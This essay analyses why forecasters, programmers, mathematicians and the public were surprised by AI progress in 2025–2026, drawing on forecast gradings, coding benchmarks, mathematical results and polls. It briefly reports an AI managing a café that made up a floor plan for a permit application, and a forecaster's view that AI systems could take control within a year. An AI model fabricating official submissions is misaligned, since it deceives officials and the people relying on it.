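| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Personal-assistant agents appear but few people use them | Correct |

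In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change that takes 10 months in the scenario takes about 15 in reality. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the estimate relied on measures far removed from what AI can do in practice. One of the authors replied on the blog that the lowest-scoring item, how much AI speeds up research, scored low mostly because they had revised their estimate of its starting point.

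*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent in August. The biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, which the survey it used showed no sign of. It also judged the prediction about China to be a miss, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

Revenue has exceeded the scenario's forecast for 2026, but AI's abilities appear to be behind it. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annual revenue, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales came to an annual rate of $68 billion. But the model behind the scenario implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete three-week software tasks with 80 percent reliability. GPT-6 Astra can complete one-week tasks with 50 percent reliability. If its 50 percent horizon is four to six times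 as long as its 80 percent horizon, as in METR's first study, it can complete tasks of only 7 to 10 hours with 80 percent reliability.

The scenario's authors kept changing their minds about when the most important events would happen. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's models, expected slower progress, and it recalls that three of them moved towards its view during 2025. Two of the three moved back in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's forecasters found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later they thought many of its details were alarmingly close to reality.

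### Coding agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade of work. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Rob Wiblin describes many similar reversals, including his own, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. He had been about to publish a video on why experts expected AGI later than before.

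The table sets these reactions beside the systems' measured progress.

| Date | Coding systems | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | In a METR trial, AI made experienced programmers slower | Programmers in the trial thought it made them faster |
| August 2025 | Best SWE-bench score 74.5 percent; GPT-5 handles 2.3-hour tasks | Many people regard GPT-5 as a failure |
| September 2025 | | Claude Code's revenue passes a rate of $500 million a year |
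| November and December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9 percent and handles 5-hour tasks | Tens of thousands of programmers praise AI agents |
| January to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 handles 12-hour tasks | Anthropic's revenue rate nearly triples |
| May 2026 | | Anthropic's revenue reaches a rate of $47 billion a year |

Opus 4.5 was better than earlier models, but its time horizon was close to the previous year's trend. Wiblin in effect argues that AI agents had crossed a usefulness threshold, and measurements of programmers' speed fit this explanation fairly well. In METR's trial, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, so programmers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. A later METR study found speeds of 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported that their coding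 speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Their answers may be far too high, since the programmers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down. But a rise from 0.84 to 1.2 times normal speed would be enough for people to use AI every day instead of abandoning it.

Inattention explains less of the surprise, since Karpathy had tried the agents in October and Wiblin interviews AI researchers for a living. Still, both might have been less surprised if they had relied more on measurements than on the general mood. Wiblin points out that GPT-5 was on trend when people called it a failure, and that the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024. Claude Code's sales had also shown by September 2025 that many programmers found it worth paying for.

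Unreleased models probably mattered very little in this case, because programmers were reacting to a product they could buy. A reader of the AI 2027 grading guessed from the short gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that customers got the best coding agents only about a month after the AI companies had them.

Some evidence points to unusually fast progress on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to handle such tasks at about four times the length of METR's horizon, but the real multiple seemed to be about 20. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that fivefold error equals about eight months of progress. It doesn't prove a jump, because the gap may have been widening for a long time before anyone measured it.

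If a threshold explains the change, people whose work is harder for AI should have noticed much less, and they seem to have. A café manager, for example, had little reason to be as astonished as Karpathy. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manages two baristas, orders supplies and deals with officials. It once made up a floor plan for a permit application, and it bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3 percent of tasks.

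Companies and investors reacted within months. Chip rental prices rose, and Wiblin reports that the technology industry was investing perhaps $600 billion in AI in 2026. The revenue figures are better evidence of surprise than the investment, because companies had planned much of the investment before the new agents appeared.

### From the olympiad to open problems

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal, and took days to solve some of the problems. A year later, systems from two companies scored 35, enough for a gold medal. Anyone who had seen the 2024 result had good reason to expect a gold medal soon, but forecasters in 2022 didn't have that evidence.

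The next step was research. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin reports that this was an ordinary language model without mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one succeeded. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so few had tried to disprove it. The proof also used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. The result may therefore owe as much to wide knowledge and persistence as to superior reasoning.

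On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were treating famous problems. They wrote that models' mathematical abilities had "improved dramatically" over "the last few months", to the point of solving major open problems in many fields (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, describes growing alarm among mathematicians.

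*25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the medallists objected to AI companies' goals and didn't dispute what AI could do. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, so companies are wrong to treat it as a benchmark. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. The signatures show how many people shared the objection, but not how many were surprised. The medallists' haste is better evidence of surprise. Tao regretted that they had written the declaration in a week, without the wider consultation behind an earlier statement by mathematicians, but the situation had seemed too urgent for that.

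Other mathematicians reacted differently. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Proofs and Prompts* that the objections "will not age well". He placed AI in a long series of changes in what counts as a proof, including computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. His job gives him a reason to favour this view, but his prediction shows that somebody close to the technology could see the same events as a continuation. Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, explained his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He had published a blog post on 12 August about what kinds of mathematics language models are good at, so inattention is a poor explanation for the reactions of at least some mathematicians in this debate.

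A threshold fits mathematics well because a proof with one serious gap proves nothing. If models were improving steadily before they crossed it, tests with easier questions should show this. FrontierMath scores partly do, but they also include a large jump. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score from 2 percent to 24 percent. By the end of 2025 the best score had risen to 40.7 percent. The steepest rise came more than a year before most mathematicians reacted, on a test that few people outside the field followed.

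Progress may have sped up again in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster around February, and the first model to produce major mathematical results was among those with the lower loss. Real acceleration is therefore a stronger explanation for the surprise in mathematics than in software, where the best-known change of opinion happened earlier, in December 2025.

The computing power used also made the September result look more sudden. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of work for one agent if all of them worked throughout. No ordinary customer could have run so many agents, so outsiders could not easily judge from the products on sale what a developer could achieve by concentrating its chips on one problem.

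### What outsiders couldn't see

If a developer's private model is always a few months ahead of its public one, public progress is as smooth as private progress, because customers see the same improvements later. Outsiders are surprised when the gap changes, or when a developer announces what a private model has done.

Suppose a developer's private models improve at a steady pace, and its public models are one month behind them in January and six months behind in November. Over those ten months, customers see only five months of progress and may conclude that AI is slowing down. If the developer then cuts the gap back to one month in December, customers see six months of progress in a single month, even though the private models have kept improving at the same pace.

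Something like the first part of this example may have happened in 2026. The reader guessed early in the year that the gap was one month. In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced the result on the unit distance problem, and by November both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly holding back models much more powerful than those they were selling. Nobody outside the companies has measured how many months the gap is.

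The clearest case of surprise at events inside a company came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical pace, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They called the acceleration "very unexpected" and five months ahead of AI 2027. They now expected 2027 to bring an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029.

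These forecasters are among the best informed outside the companies, and they had published a detailed scenario of AI speeding up its own development. Their surprise is strong evidence that inattention is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that progress jumped, because the change in November was to an estimate of something that had been going on for months. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Near the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would have been much closer to what the forecasters expected.

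Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. Even earlier, in March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

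Mowshowitz is right that the information was public, but outsiders had good reason to discount it. AI companies benefit when investors believe progress is fast, and AI employees' estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records gave forecasters better evidence. Part of the surprise therefore came from information that existed but outsiders couldn't check.

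Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, now thought AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, whose autumn 2025 interviews had emphasised how far AI was from doing whole jobs, expected superintelligence by 2030. People who change their minds attract more attention, so we can't infer from these examples how common such reversals were. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remained.

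### Public opinion

Repeated surveys give a better idea of what ordinary people noticed. The table shows two series from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| Share of American adults | 2021 | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Have ever used ChatGPT | | | 18% | 23% | 34% |

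Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and then hardly changed for two years, although AI improved enormously in that time. Use of ChatGPT grew gradually. The rise in concern followed the "ChatGPT moment" that *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes, but that moment did not involve a large jump in technology. OpenAI had been selling similar models to developers for months before it released one as a free chatbot. Most people reacted when they could try AI or read about others trying it, so access and publicity probably mattered more than any change in the systems' abilities.

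Few Americans regarded AI as an urgent national problem even after that. At the end of 2025, 0.625 percent named technology as the country's most important problem, only slightly more than the year before. This question measures concern about AI only roughly, since someone who is very worried about AI may still name the cost of living first. AI 2027 judged that people were paying much more attention to AI in August 2026 than a year earlier, even though its chosen survey showed no change.

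Experts' views changed while these public measures stayed almost flat. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would affect the world by 2040. Pew's 2025 figures predate the reaction to Opus 4.5, so they can't show whether the wider public noticed the same change.
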